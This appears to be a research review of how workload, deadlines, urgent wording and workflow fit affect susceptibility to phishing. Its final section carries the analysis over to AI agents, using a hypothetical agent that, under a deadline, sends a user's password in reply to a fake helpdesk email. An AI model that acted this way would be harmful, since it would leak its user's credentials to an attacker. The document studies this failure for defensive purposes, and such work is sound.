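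The reminder may also have made people more suspicious without making them any better at telling phishing from legitimate email. A judge with a d′ of 1 and a strong reluctance to call anything phishing (c = 1) would be right 62% of the time on a test in which half the emails are phishing. A reminder that removed only this reluctance would raise accuracy to 69%. If load makes people more inclined to let messages through, greater suspicion would also offset that effect. Separate figures for phishing caught and legitimate emails wrongly flagged would show whether the reminder improved people's ability to tell the two apart or only made them more suspicious.

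Forewarning raised sensitivity in *Phishing for the Truth*, which gives some reason to expect a real improvement. But the forewarned participants took longer to decide, which a busy employee may not be willing to do.

### Rewards and threats

Lu and colleagues found that the reminder mattered more for phishing emails that promised a gain, such as a gift card, than for those that threatened a loss, such as a locked account. According to Head, this is because threats put people on guard even without a reminder, whereas an offer raises no immediate concern.

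In the Binghamton article, Jiang instead calls the threats "hardest to detect, no matter what you do". Both accounts fit the finding that a reminder does little for threatening emails, but they have opposite practical implications. If people already check such emails carefully, they need no extra help, but if they check and are still deceived, they need better evidence, such as a clear display of where a link leads.

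Lyu and colleagues' experiment adds to the doubt, because its deadline did significant harm only when the fraud threatened a loss. The two studies used different materials, and an especially clumsy prize offer or convincing imitation of a bank could easily outweigh any general difference between gains and losses.

The university articles recommend giving employees more reminders for reward scams. This may be hard to do, because the email system would first have to recognise a message as a likely reward scam, and if it were sure, it could simply block the message. Tailored reminders would therefore be useful mainly when the filter is uncertain.

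### Interruptions and the timing of warnings

A reminder is itself an interruption, and people who are already busy may not take it in. Jenkins and colleagues studied this with security warnings, first teaching 24 people which permissions a browser extension could safely request and which were malicious, and making them pass a quiz. In a brain scanner, the participants then accepted or rejected permission warnings in three conditions: while remembering a seven-digit code, after they had finished with the code, and with no code at all.

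| When the warning appeared | Wrong responses |
|---|---|
| While remembering the code | 22.9% |
| After recalling the code | 8.8% |
| No code to remember | 7.4% |

Holding seven digits in mind roughly tripled the error rate. Forgetting the security goal is unlikely to explain this, because the warning filled the screen and required a decision. The scans suggest that people had trouble retrieving what they had learned. Activity in the medial temporal lobe, a region involved in memory for facts, was lower while they were remembering the digits, and people with larger drops tended to have larger increases in errors. That correlation is uncertain because the study had only 24 people.

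The participants had learned the list of malicious permissions shortly before, so their memory of it was probably fragile. An office worker who has known for years to be wary of strange links may recall that knowledge more easily under load. Still, the experiment shows that load can impair a security decision even when people know they are making one.

Once people were done with the code, load had almost no effect on errors. In a second experiment, 856 people online saw a message offering to remove unwanted software from their browser. Some saw it at a natural pause, such as after a video or while a page loaded, and others saw it while they were typing or in the middle of the video. Showing the message at pauses reduced the interference. Head's suggestion to prompt people as they switch from another task to their email fits this result better than a pop-up in the middle of the task would.

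Interruptions while reading an email seem to do less harm. Slifkin and Neider (2024), in *An In-Depth Examination of Interruptions' Effect on Email Classification Behavior*, gave people 100 real emails to judge, half of them phishing. In one trial out of five, a maths problem interrupted them three seconds after the email appeared. Across three experiments, the researchers varied the interruption's length, difficulty and similarity to the email task. Interrupted participants took longer but were no less accurate. In an earlier study by the same pair, a limited number of interruptions had improved accuracy.

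*Gone Phishing* (Slifkin, 2024), the doctoral thesis on these experiments, reports eye-tracking evidence that people reread parts of the email after an interruption. This suggests that they kept up their accuracy by taking more time to recover information they had lost, which was still on the screen. They were also unlikely to forget their goal, since judging emails was the main task and they next had to press a button for "phishing" or "legitimate". An employee who returns from a phone call to a half-read invoice has no such reminder and may remember only that the invoice needs paying.

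### Fuller inboxes

In an office, cognitive load usually comes from having too much to do rather than from memorising a string of digits. Zhuo and colleagues recreated this with 26 university students and staff, who stood in for a sick colleague organising an event. Each participant completed two 15-minute sessions, one with 15 emails and the other with 30 emails and twice as much event planning. Each session included two phishing emails.

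The heavier session was more demanding. Participants rated it as harder work, and a wristband sensor recorded more of the brief changes in skin conductance that accompany arousal. They spent an average of 11 seconds on each email, compared with 21 in the lighter session. Yet fewer of the 26 participants clicked on a phishing link or attachment in the heavier session (8) than in the lighter one (12).

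The difference was not statistically significant. With so few people, the results are compatible with anything from a fall of about 40 percentage points in the click rate under the heavier load to a rise of about 10. A large increase in clicking is therefore unlikely in this setting, but a small one is still possible.

Part of the explanation is that busy people left more emails unopened. To click on a phishing link, someone has to open the email and then be deceived by it, and load may make the first step less likely but the second more likely. Suppose load cuts the share of phishing emails people open from 90% to 60%, but raises the share of opened ones that deceive them from 40% to 55%. Clicks would fall from 36% to 33% of all phishing emails, even though each opened email had become more dangerous. Zhuo and colleagues counted unopened emails as not clicked, so their main result cannot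 separate the two steps.

The interviews support this explanation. More than half the participants ignored at least three of the four phishing emails as irrelevant to their work. One participant who finished the lighter session early went back to the unimportant messages and clicked on links in phishing emails. Narrow attention protected participants here from emails unrelated to their work, though it could also make people miss a warning sign inside an email they are working on.

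The researchers then compared phishing emails that seemed relevant to the event with less relevant ones. In the heavier session, 8 people clicked on the relevant email and nobody clicked on the other. In the lighter session, 11 clicked on the relevant email and 5 on the other. The preference for relevant emails was statistically significant only in the heavier session, so the researchers suggested that relevance matters more under load. But the evidence for this is very weak. Eight people clicked on only the relevant email in the heavier session, compared with seven in the lighter one, so a single person's clicks account for much of the contrast. Load also did not make the relevant emails more dangerous, since clicks on them fell from 11 to 8.

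*Eyes on the Phish(er)* describes a larger experiment by several of the same researchers. They randomly assigned 115 people to handle 20 or 30 emails in 15 minutes, again in a role-play, and did not tell them that each inbox contained 4 phishing emails. People with 30 emails spent a third less time on each one and fell for an average of 2.60 phishing emails, compared with 2.79 in the other group. This result is more informative than the earlier one because it suggests that any increase in the phishing emails' success rate from the heavier workload was no more than about 4 percentage points.

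However, neither the participants' ratings of their workload nor the eye-tracking measures of load differed significantly between the groups. The phishing emails were also so convincing that only one of the 115 participants avoided all four, which left little room for susceptibility to increase.

When the researchers later asked people why they had fallen for the phishing emails, time pressure was the second most common reason, after trust in the sender. It came up in 69 of 226 explanations, even though people with 50% more emails to process had been no more likely to fall for the phishing. Both groups may have felt hurried, or people may blame haste because it is less embarrassing than having been fooled.

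Studies that ask people to judge each email explicitly have mixed results. In one experiment in *So Many Phish, So Little Time* (Sarno and Neider, 2021), a higher email load made the task seem harder. In another, it reduced accuracy when half the emails were phishing. But participants detected phishing at close to chance level in all three experiments, so the tests were poorly suited to measuring how much load impairs people who are normally good at it.

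### Trains and puzzles

*The Role of Cue Utilization and Cognitive Load* (Nasser, Morrison and colleagues, 2020) tested divided attention more like that of a control room. Fifty students routed trains on one screen while judging emails as trustworthy or suspicious on another. They had seven seconds to decide whether to reroute each train, and the number of railway lines rose from two to three and then four. The students knew the study was about phishing. Their performance did not get worse as lines were added, and if anything it improved slightly.

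Everyone did the easiest condition first and the hardest last, so practice could have hidden any harm from load. The students could also answer emails at their own pace, so they could wait for a quiet moment between trains. Every condition included trains, so the experiment cannot show whether merely having a second task does harm.

The scores also don't seem to fit the paper's definition of them, which is phishing emails correctly identified divided by all emails answered. Half the emails were phishing, so a perfect student would score about 0.5, yet the students who were better at using cues averaged 0.54 and the others 0.46. If the score actually counts all correct answers, the students scored close to chance, and load could hardly have made them worse.

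In *Eye Tracking Study to Analyze Context Encoding During Phishing Decision Making* (Xu and Rajivan, 2026), 48 students took on a fictional identity and sorted 50 emails without knowing that the study was about phishing. The abstract describes the load as "concurrent puzzle solving", but according to the method section the students solved the puzzles before they saw any emails. Half the students counted mathematical symbols in 2 images and the other half in 20. Those with 20 found the work more demanding, but the two groups did not differ significantly in sensitivity (d′) or response bias (c).

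This experiment therefore tests the after-effects of mental work, which are closer to tiredness than to load, because the students' working memory was free again by the time they read the emails. The students may also have tired slightly during the email task. Their average c rose from 0.79 in the first half to 0.90 in the second, meaning they became slightly more willing to treat emails as legitimate. The change fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.057), and boredom or growing familiarity with the task could equally have caused it.

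### Why the experiments disagree

| Study | Participants | Extra load | Looking for phishing? | Effect of load |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | 977 in two experiments | More to remember | Yes | Less accurate |
| Zhuo and colleagues | 26 | 30 emails, not 15 | Asked only to report suspicious emails | No significant change |
| *Eyes on the Phish(er)* | 115 | 30 emails, not 20 | No | No significant change |
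| Nasser and colleagues | 50 | Up to 4 railway lines, not 2 | Yes | No significant change |
| Xu and Rajivan | 48 | 20 puzzles, not 2, before the emails | No | No significant change |

Sample size might explain why the results differ. An experiment with two groups of 24, like Xu and Rajivan's, has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.8 standard deviations. To have the same chance of detecting a difference of 0.18, the rough estimate for Lu and colleagues' first experiment, a researcher would need about 1,000 people. The smaller studies could therefore have missed an effect of that size even if it was present in all of them. But in three of the four, the result leaned towards better performance under load, so chance would also have to explain the reversed direction.

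The kind of load probably matters more than the amount. Load seems to do most harm when people can't adjust how they work to get around it. People with a full inbox can skip messages, and students routing trains can leave an email until the next train has gone, but people holding eight digits in mind have to keep remembering them while they judge an email. The harm was large in Jenkins and colleagues' experiment, where participants had to remember a code and respond to a warning within seconds.

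Lu and colleagues' participants and Nasser and colleagues' students were all looking for phishing, so whether people were looking for it does not by itself explain the pattern. It does affect what each experiment can show about forgetting. People who never had the goal of checking for phishing cannot forget it, which may be why extra load made no difference in *Eyes on the Phish(er)*. Nasser and colleagues' students could not easily forget it either, because they had to choose between "trustworthy" and "suspicious" for each email. Forgetting should be most common among people who learn about phishing in advance and then do a job that never mentions it again, as most employees do after security training. None of these null results comes from an experiment with this setup.

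### Email volume and overload at work

Studies in workplaces and universities more consistently link high workload to phishing susceptibility, but they are correlational. Vishwanath and colleagues (2011) surveyed people targeted by a real phishing attack. According to Zhuo and colleagues' summary, people with a higher email load were more likely to respond to email out of habit, and so more likely to be deceived by phishing emails with urgent wording. Zhuo and colleagues also cite a simulated campaign in a healthcare setting, in which employees with a higher workload were more likely to click on phishing links. Because the campaign recorded real clicks, it is stronger evidence about behaviour than a survey of self-reported mistakes.

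Workload may cause the clicks, but busy employees also differ from others in many ways. Someone in purchasing or patient admissions may get a lot of email and also have to open strangers' attachments for work. People who answer every message promptly may attract more messages and feel more overloaded as a result. And as in the AARP survey on stress, victims may remember the period as harder than it was.

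The difference from the inbox experiments could also be real. A habit of answering email without thinking takes weeks or months to form, so a 15-minute session with extra messages would not produce it. A year of heavy workload might make someone more susceptible even on a quiet morning. The laboratory sessions ended after 15 minutes whether or not people had read every email, whereas an employee may have to deal with all of theirs by the end of the day.

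An employer could distinguish these explanations by sending each employee simulated phishing emails at random times and recording which ones they opened and how many messages and meetings they had at the time. If the same employee clicks more often in busy hours than in quiet ones, their job and personality can't explain the difference. If busy employees click more than others but no more in their own busy hours, habit or the nature of the job is the more likely cause, and a reminder timed for busy moments wouldn't address it.

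## Urgent wording and requests that fit the reader's work

Attackers rarely control how busy their targets are, but they can include an urgency cue, wording that claims the reader must respond quickly, such as "reply within the hour". An urgency cue can appear without time pressure, as when a relaxed reader receives an urgent message, and vice versa. The two are easy to confuse, and *Modeling Behavioral Signals in Job Scams* (2026) puts both in a single category, "urgency/time pressure".

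Suppose an accounts clerk receives a fake invoice that seems to come from a regular supplier and gives new bank details. In the calm version, payment is due in the usual 30 days. In the urgent version, the supplier will stop deliveries unless the money arrives by noon. The clerk may have a free morning, or only ten minutes to finish the day's payments.

| | Calm invoice | Urgent invoice |
|---|---|---|
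| Free morning | The clerk has time to compare the bank details with earlier invoices, but the wording gives no reason to | The clerk has time to phone the supplier, but may pay at once out of worry, or may find the threat suspicious |
| Ten minutes left | The clerk may skip the comparison because other invoices are waiting | The clerk has little time to check, and the threat may either distract from the bank details or give the fraud away |

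Urgent wording can make people hurry even when nothing limits their time, but only if they believe it. Extra time may not help a clerk who believes the threat in a fake invoice and pays immediately. Advice to distrust urgent emails can't help the clerk spot a fake invoice that is calmly worded, however rushed the clerk is.

Experiments on deadlines compare the rows of this table, and studies of urgent wording compare its columns. An experiment would have to vary both to show whether urgent wording does more harm to hurried readers than to unhurried ones.

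### How urgency could mislead a reader

The usual explanation for the effect of urgency comes from the heuristic-systematic model, a theory of how people judge messages. In systematic processing, readers examine the content and compare it with what they know, while in heuristic processing they rely on rules of thumb, such as "an email with the supplier's logo comes from the supplier". Shang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical basis and occurrence of internet fraud victimisation*, explain that people want a certain level of confidence in their judgement, called the sufficiency threshold. If a rule of thumb gives them enough confidence, they stop there. Otherwise, they are likely to read more carefully, and what they find may overturn their first impression.

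Urgency could interfere with this in two ways. The clerk might settle for less confidence because noon is approaching, or might be thinking too much about the deliveries to notice the new bank details. In the drift-diffusion model, the first would lower caution (a) and the second would lower the quality of the evidence (v).

The theory also allows the opposite result. A threat to stop deliveries raises the stakes, so the clerk may want more confidence than usual and read the invoice twice. The heuristic-systematic model therefore doesn't predict on its own that urgent emails will deceive more people.

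There is also less evidence linking careless reading to falling for fraud than the idea's popularity suggests. Shang and colleagues reviewed 17 studies, which consistently associated heuristic processing with falling for online fraud. But only three reported data on the path from how people processed a message to their susceptibility. In one of these, heuristic processing roughly doubled the likelihood of falling for phishing by email and on Facebook.

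In Vishwanath and colleagues' survey of phishing targets, urgent wording made people think more about the email, but the extra thought went to the urgent request and left less attention for signs of deception. In *Phishing Susceptibility* (Wang et al., 2012), a survey by the same five researchers, people who paid more attention to the urgent wording were more likely to respond, while those who paid more attention to signs of deception were less likely to.

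These findings fit narrowed attention better than a general lack of effort. They also agree with Rothert's eye-tracking results, in which attention to urgent and threatening wording was associated with worse judgement. But neither survey compared an urgent email with a calm one. People also answered from memory, and someone who replied because of a threat will naturally remember the threat better than the sender's address.

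### Urgency and authority in the workplace

Many studies of persuasion in phishing use the psychologist Robert Cialdini's six principles. Two of them, authority and scarcity, often appear alongside urgency. An email uses authority when it seems to come from someone the reader ought to obey, and scarcity when it offers something in short supply or for a short time.

Williams, Hinds and Joinson (2018) studied clicks on simulated phishing emails at work. According to the summary in *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026), urgency and authority both raised click rates, and authority had the stronger effect. The researchers coded each email for the two cues and estimated their effects statistically. The urgent emails may therefore also have differed from the others in subject or design, which could have affected the clicks.

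Other studies disagree about which cue is stronger. *Breaching the Human Firewall* (Butavicius, Parsons and colleagues, 2016) compared authority, scarcity and social proof (the suggestion that other people are already doing something), and found authority the most effective at convincing people that a link was safe. According to *Maladaptive Behaviour in Phishing Susceptibility* (Raywood-Burke, Jones and Morgan, 2023), De Bona and Paci (2020) found urgency more effective than authority. In a field experiment with 2,624 students, also summarised in *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, authority made people less likely to comply. Students may have less reason to obey an unfamiliar official than employees have to obey a director.

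*Breaking Bad Email Habits* describes a mock phishing experiment on 474 students that varied how pleasant, arousing and certain an email's message was. Pleasant and uncertain messages drew more clicks, but arousal had no significant effect. This is some evidence that urgency does not work by agitating people, because if it did, other emotionally arousing messages should also draw more clicks. However, the arousal in a mock email may be much milder than the fear of losing a supplier.

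*Exploring User Risk Factors and Target Groups for Phishing Victimization in Pakistan* (2025) reports a larger effect of urgency. Average susceptibility was 0.695 for emails with urgency cues and 0.529 for those without, a gap of 17 percentage points if each response was scored 0 or 1, as the standard deviations suggest. Urgency had the strongest effect of all the email features in the study, while wording about personal risk seemed to make people more vigilant. However, the paper tests these differences with Levene's test, which compares the spread of two groups, not their averages, so its very small p-value is not direct evidence that urgency increases susceptibility.

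*Modeling Behavioral Signals in Job Scams* is unusual because it looks at whether people paid. Payments were so concentrated in encounters with urgency cues that the odds ratio was infinite (p = 0.005), which the paper attributes to its small sample. Urgency may be a result of a victim's interest as well as a cause of it, because a scammer who senses that a victim is about to pay has good reason to start demanding money quickly.

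### Urgency without a deadline

Raywood-Burke and colleagues tested urgent wording without time pressure. They asked 271 people in Britain to play an employee called Christie and say, with no time limit, whether they would respond to each of 30 emails. The emails covered five subjects, each with a plain version and versions that used different persuasion techniques. The table gives the share of people who chose to respond.

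| Subject | Plain | Urgent | Authority | Authority and urgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice | 83.0% | 87.5% | 84.9% | 85.6% |
| Pay or leave | 51.3% | 77.5% | 70.5% | 72.3% |
| Survey | 46.9% | 25.1% | 69.0% | 40.5% |
| Loss of access | 36.9% | 41.0% | 43.2% | 48.7% |
| Conference | 24.4% | 38.0% | 69.7% | 46.1% |

Urgency raised the average response rate across the five email topics by only 5 percentage points, from 49% to 54%, but its effect varied widely by topic. It raised responses by 26 points for emails about pay or leave and lowered them by 22 points for surveys. It made no significant difference for emails about loss of access or for invoices, where most people already responded to the plain version. The 14-point rise for conference invitations narrowly missed the paper's significance threshold, which the researchers had made very strict because they ran 146 tests.

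The difference may arise because some requests have real deadlines. Payroll departments close their books on a fixed day, but surveys are rarely needed back the same day. Adding urgency to authority also reduced responses to the survey by 29 points and to the conference invitation by 24, so urgency can make an email fail when it would otherwise have worked.

These results show how willing participants were to respond, but not whether they noticed a deception. The emails were plain text without sender addresses or working links, so participants had little to check. Responding could also be reasonable, since a real employee should usually deal with an invoice. Each combination of subject and technique had only one email, so some of the differences may come from the researchers' particular wording.

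### Urgent wording under a deadline

Urgency and time pressure might compound each other, since an urgent request could use up what little attention a hurried reader has. They might also partly cancel out, if people can recognise a familiar scare tactic in a few seconds but need longer to spot a subtler approach. Auton and Sturman (2025) examined persuasion principles and time constraints together in *Persuasion under pressure*. In an earlier honours thesis that they supervised, *The Relationship Between Social Persuasion Strategies, Phishing Features and Email Exposure Time*, Tanvir (2020) tested the same two factors and found no interaction between them. The thesis may be an early account of the same research, though the published article could also use new data.

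In the thesis, 136 people sorted emails in much the same way as in Valenzuela's experiment, with the same limits of 7 or 15 seconds per email. Of the 60 emails, 20 were phishing, and participants did not know the study was about phishing. Some emails used authority or scarcity, others used social proof or reciprocity (the feeling that one should return a favour), and the rest used no persuasion principle. Scarcity is the closest of these to urgency, and Tanvir's example is a demand to respond within 24 hours or have an account blocked.

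Each person's score was H − F, the share of phishing emails caught minus the share of genuine emails wrongly flagged. The average score was 0.21 when people had 15 seconds to view each email and 0.10 when they had 7. By persuasion principle, it was 0.21 for emails using authority or scarcity and 0.20 for emails using none, but 0.09 for those using reciprocity or social proof. The shorter viewing time lowered scores by about the same amount whichever principle the email used (p = 0.57 for the interaction).

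Tanvir had expected people's advantage on authority and scarcity to grow when time was short, because these tactics are common and people should recognise them quickly. The result supports neither that idea nor compounding. But each principle appeared in only four phishing emails, so catching one more changed a person's H by 0.25. Scores in the 7-second group were also already low, which left little room for urgency to lower them further. The experiment makes a large interaction unlikely, but it could easily have missed a modest one.

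Phishing emails that invoked authority or scarcity were also no harder to tell from legitimate emails than plainly worded phishing was. If urgency reliably distracted people from signs of deception, we would expect them to score lower on scarcity emails. Something may have offset the distraction, and the most obvious explanation is that people have learned to associate urgency with fraud.

### Urgency as a warning sign

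When people explain how they judged a message, some count urgency in its favour and others count it against. In *Engineered Persuasion* (2026), a study of personalised phishing emails written by language models, 52.4% of the comments that judged urgency or pressure good or bad counted it in the email's favour, and 47.6% counted it against. One participant said a warning about delays after 48 hours "got me thinking". Another asked, "Why must this be urgent? why the pressure?" In *Assessing AI-Generated vs. Human-Authored Spear Phishing SMS Attacks* (2024), eight of the 25 people interviewed about text messages mentioned urgent wording. Two said it made them more likely to click, and six said it made them less likely.

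People may not accurately report how urgency affects them. Williams, Hinds and Joinson found that employees reported relying on signs such as whether the sender was authentic, even though authority and urgency influenced their clicks. Someone who says urgent messages are always suspicious may be thinking of obvious scams, and may never have noticed being hurried by a message that looked normal.

People may have become more suspicious over time because they have seen the same persuasive tactics repeatedly. Zielinska, Welk and colleagues (2016), in *A Temporal Analysis of Persuasion Principles in Phishing Emails*, examined 887 phishing emails from three American universities and found that appeals to scarcity became more common over the years, while appeals to reciprocity and social proof became less common. Tanvir explains the higher scores for authority and scarcity with inoculation theory,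 which holds that repeated exposure to a persuasive tactic builds resistance to it.

Such resistance can also make people suspicious of legitimate emails. *A Survey on the Principles of Persuasion as a Social Engineering Strategy* (2024) describes a study in which emails that combined authority with scarcity aroused the most suspicion, whether they were phishing or legitimate. That looks like a change in response bias. The judge in the earlier example catches 80% of phishing emails and wrongly flags 20% of legitimate ones. If urgent wording lowered this judge's c from 0 to −0.34 and left d′ unchanged, the judge would catch 88% of urgent phishing emails but also flag 31% of urgent legitimate ones. A clerk who reacts this way would ignore more fake threats, but also more real warnings from suppliers who are about to stop deliveries.

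Crude wording probably makes an urgent request easier to recognize as phishing. "FINAL WARNING: act NOW or lose your account" resembles the examples in training courses, whereas a colleague might write "Could you get this into today's payment run?" Both ask for speed, but people have less reason to associate the second with fraud. None of the experiments above tested this directly by writing the same urgent request in both styles. Tanvir's results do show that visible flaws help, since people caught 40% of phishing emails with a spelling or grammar mistake, a wrong sender address and a suspicious link, but only 15% of those with just one flaw.

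It is less clear that formal training produces this resistance. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues studied more than 19,500 employees of an American health system. Employees outside the control group saw training material immediately after clicking a simulated phishing link. The training lowered the average failure rate by only about 2 percentage points, perhaps partly because more than half the training sessions ended within 10 seconds. Training could still have a larger effect on crudely urgent emails, which an average over all emails would hide.

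### The NIST Phish Scale

Some emails succeed without urgency because they ask for something the reader already expects to do. Tanvir mentions a 2018 fraud in which scammers posed as firms' existing suppliers and asked the firms to update the bank details for payment. Workflow fit is how closely a request matches what its recipient is already doing or expects to be asked. The same invoice fits an accounts clerk's work well but not a laboratory technician's.

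*NIST Phish Scale User Guide* (Dawkins and Jacobs, 2023) describes a method for rating how hard a phishing email is for people to detect. The rater first counts the email's cues, because fewer cues make an email harder to detect. The guide lists 23 kinds of cue, including spelling mistakes, misleading links, generic greetings and urgent wording. Up to 8 cues is rated "few", 9 to 14 is "some", and 15 or more is "many".

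The rater then assesses premise alignment, which is how well the email's story matches the recipients' work. The rater gives each of five elements an even score from 0 to 8. The rating is the sum of the first four scores minus the fifth, which covers training and warnings, because these make the email easier to detect. The table shows illustrative scores for the fake invoice.

| Element | Accounts clerk | Laboratory technician |
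|---|---|---|
| Resembles a workplace process | 8 | 2 |
| Is relevant to the recipient's job | 8 | 0 |
| Matches other events, such as the end of the financial year | 2 | 2 |
| Raises concern about not clicking | 4 | 2 |
| Has been the subject of training or warnings (subtracted) | 2 | 2 |
| Premise alignment | 20 | 4 |

A rating of 18 or more is strong, 11 to 17 is medium, and 10 or less is weak. If the invoice has six cues, the scale rates it "very difficult" for the clerk and "moderately difficult" for the technician. With 15 or more cues, it would be "moderately difficult" for the clerk as well, so on this scale a badly made invoice sent to the clerk is about as hard to detect as a well-made one sent to the technician.

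The scale treats urgency inconsistently, which reflects the mixed evidence. Each urgent phrase counts as a cue, which makes the email easier to detect, but a threat of serious consequences also raises the score on the fourth element, which makes the email harder to detect. Adding "pay by noon or we will stop deliveries" to the invoice could therefore raise or lower its difficulty rating, depending on how many other cues it has. Resemblance to a business process also counts both as a cue and as part of premise alignment.

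Premise alignment is also broader than workflow fit, because it includes fear of consequences and previous training. Its first two elements come closest to workflow fit, so a researcher interested only in fit would have to report those two separately from the rest.

### Fit and clicking in field campaigns

NIST developed the scale to explain why click rates in its own phishing exercises varied from 3.2% to 49.3%. It attributed the variation to the recipients' context, such as whether the message matched their expectations. Because the scale is based on those exercises, a fair test of it needs results from another organisation.

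Rozema and Davis (2025), in *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, studied 12,511 employees at a financial technology company. Each employee received one simulated phishing email, assigned at random from 19 templates that the company's security staff had rated for difficulty with the scale. The click rate was 7.0% for easy emails and 15.0% for hard ones. The rating accounted for only 0.7% of the variation in who clicked (η² = 0.007), partly because most people didn't click at all. A doubling of the click rate still matters to a company with thousands of employees.

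However, the easy emails had many cues and low alignment, while the hard ones had few cues and high alignment. The doubling could therefore come from better fit, fewer visible errors, or both. Rozema and Davis's results support the scale as a whole, but they can't show how much each part contributes.

Ho and colleagues found a much wider range of failure rates across the ten phishing emails that the health system sent over eight months, from 1–2% for the least successful to more than 30% for the most successful. Expert Insights' *Phishing Training Falls Short* lists rates of 1.8% for an email about an Outlook password, 27.65% for one about the dress code and 30.8% for one about vacation policy. The training lowered failure rates by 2 percentage points on average but made no difference for the vacation email.

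Dress and vacation policies apply to nearly every employee, and people expect to hear about them from their employer. Password emails are equally common at work, but they are also among the most familiar kinds of phishing. This pattern suggests that an email's fit with the reader's work matters a great deal, though the researchers didn't set out to vary it. Employees also care about their vacation, so curiosity or annoyance could have produced many of the clicks even if the email had fitted their work less well.

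A rough comparison from Raywood-Burke and colleagues' experiment suggests that an email's subject affected responses more than its urgency did. Among the plain emails, the share of people willing to respond was 59 percentage points higher for the invoice than for the conference invitation. Urgency changed the share by at most 26 points for any subject. Participants were playing an employee of a technology supplier, so the invoice probably fitted their role better than the conference invitation did, but people may also consider invoices more important.

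In interviews and written comments, people also name relevance as a reason to trust an email. Jones (2016), a doctoral thesis, found that authority, familiarity and relevance were all important when people judged whether an email was legitimate. What people say therefore matches what they click on more closely for relevance than for urgency, which many people say makes them suspicious, though some click anyway.

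A phishing email whose story fits the reader's work can still fail if its request doesn't fit. The four phishing emails in *Eyes on the Phish(er)* were all tailored to the event that participants were organising. The one that requested credit card details fooled 30% of them, compared with 70% for a fake shared document and 82% for a request to log in with a university account. People log in to things all day, but an office worker helping with a club event has little reason to type in a credit card number.

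## Four explanations of why an agent might fail under pressure

Suppose a user tells an agent to submit a bid for a contract through a government website by noon. While working, the agent receives an email that seems to come from the IT helpdesk at the user's company. The email claims that the website has locked the company's account and that a technician can unlock it if the agent replies with the password, which the agent does.

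A hurried employee might do the same. A researcher would first run the task without a deadline to find out whether the deadline mattered. If the agent sends the password just as often, pressure did not cause the failure. If the deadline did matter, the agent may have checked too little (resource limit), copied the way people behave in a rush (learned response), or put the bid ahead of a risk it had identified (goal conflict). A fourth explanation (warning sign) is that pressure in a message makes an agent safer, because urgency is typical of scams.

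### Similar behaviour and similar mechanisms

*Position* (Gupta, Nutter and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of claim about human-like failures in AI. The table applies them to the password example, using invented figures.

| Claim | Example | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural | The agent sends the password in 30% of runs with a noon deadline and 20% without | Counts from a clearly defined test |
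| Functional | Deadlines lead to stolen passwords in realistic work | The same effect across many emails, wordings and workplaces |
| Causal | The deadline shortens the agent's reasoning, so it misses the fraud | Experiments that change the supposed cause and test rival explanations |

Behaviour that matches a person's supports only the first kind of claim. According to *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026), similar choices don't show that people and models share a mechanism, but different choices do show that their mechanisms differ. The second inference is too strong, because a person and a model could use the same mechanism and still choose differently under unequal conditions. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, describe a test of complex grammar in which people beat language models after receiving instructions, training and feedback that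 the models did not get. When another researcher gave the models a few worked examples, the models did as well as people or better.

People and AI models can also behave in closely similar ways when the mechanisms probably differ. In one experiment, 83% of radiologists searching a chest scan for lung nodules failed to report a gorilla that the experimenters had added. Shin (2026), in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, gave language models 64 written radiology cases, each with a nodule and a second, dangerous finding. GPT-4o mentioned the second finding in only 8% of cases when asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule, but in nearly every case when asked for all significant findings.

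Language models do not share humans' limited capacity for attention, so Shin attributes their omissions to the instruction, which narrows what they report. With or without a deadline, an agent told only to submit a bid might similarly leave out a warning that it would give if asked about the email.

More detailed resemblances have the same weakness. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) compares how long people take on each question with how many reasoning tokens models generate. The two were correlated for GPT-OSS-120B, even after the researchers controlled for question length. But a hard question may need more steps from any solver, whatever its mechanism. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) extends the point to brain scans. Several kinds of model produced internal activity that correlated with human brain activity, including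 some with no training on the task.

### Too little checking

According to the resource-limit explanation, the agent fails because pressure leaves it too little effective processing to recognise the fraud before it replies. Recognising the fraud takes several steps, such as comparing the sender's address with the helpdesk's and recalling that IT staff never ask for passwords. The agent completes these steps only if it generates enough reasoning and picks out the relevant lines in its context.

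Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026), in *Reasoning Shift*, show that something like this happens in mathematics. They gave models olympiad-level problems either alone or after long passages of Shakespeare. With the Shakespeare, Qwen3.5-27B's reasoning fell from an average of 28,771 tokens to 16,415, and its accuracy from 74.5% to 67.8%. In a related model solving easier problems, the reasoning before the first candidate answer shrank by 12%, but the reasoning after it, where a model can check its work, shrank by 36%.

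The researchers also deleted the last 64 tokens of nearly finished reasoning and had the model write that part again. The model ended its reasoning within 64 tokens 21% of the time with no irrelevant text in the context, and 46% of the time with 16,000 tokens of irrelevant text. Because the earlier reasoning was identical in both conditions, this is causal evidence that the irrelevant text made the model stop sooner, although the experiment tested mathematics rather than phishing.

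However, a request for a password is much easier to assess than an olympiad problem, and accuracy fell mainly on the medium and hard problems. In the most extreme case, Gemini 3 Flash generated 74% fewer reasoning tokens on a set of science questions but lost less than one percentage point of accuracy. If an agent can recognise the helpdesk email as suspicious in a sentence or two, it could lose most of its reasoning and still refuse. Reduced reasoning is a more plausible explanation for failures on subtle frauds, such as a colleague's routine-sounding request for an API token.

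Experiments on attacks other than phishing give it some further support. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) found that more reasoning generally made two OpenAI models harder to attack, with important exceptions. *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) found the same benefit in smaller open models, but when attackers could see the reasoning, more of it made the models easier to attack.

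### Copying people in a hurry

The learned-response explanation is that a model picks up hurried behaviour from its training text. People wrote most of that text, and in it people with deadlines often rush, skip checks and give in to requests. The model learns this pattern by learning to predict the text. Developers then train it to act as a helpful assistant, but they can't cover every situation, and the model fills the gaps with patterns from human behaviour. On this explanation, a noon deadline makes the agent act like a hurried employee even if it has plenty of reasoning budget left.

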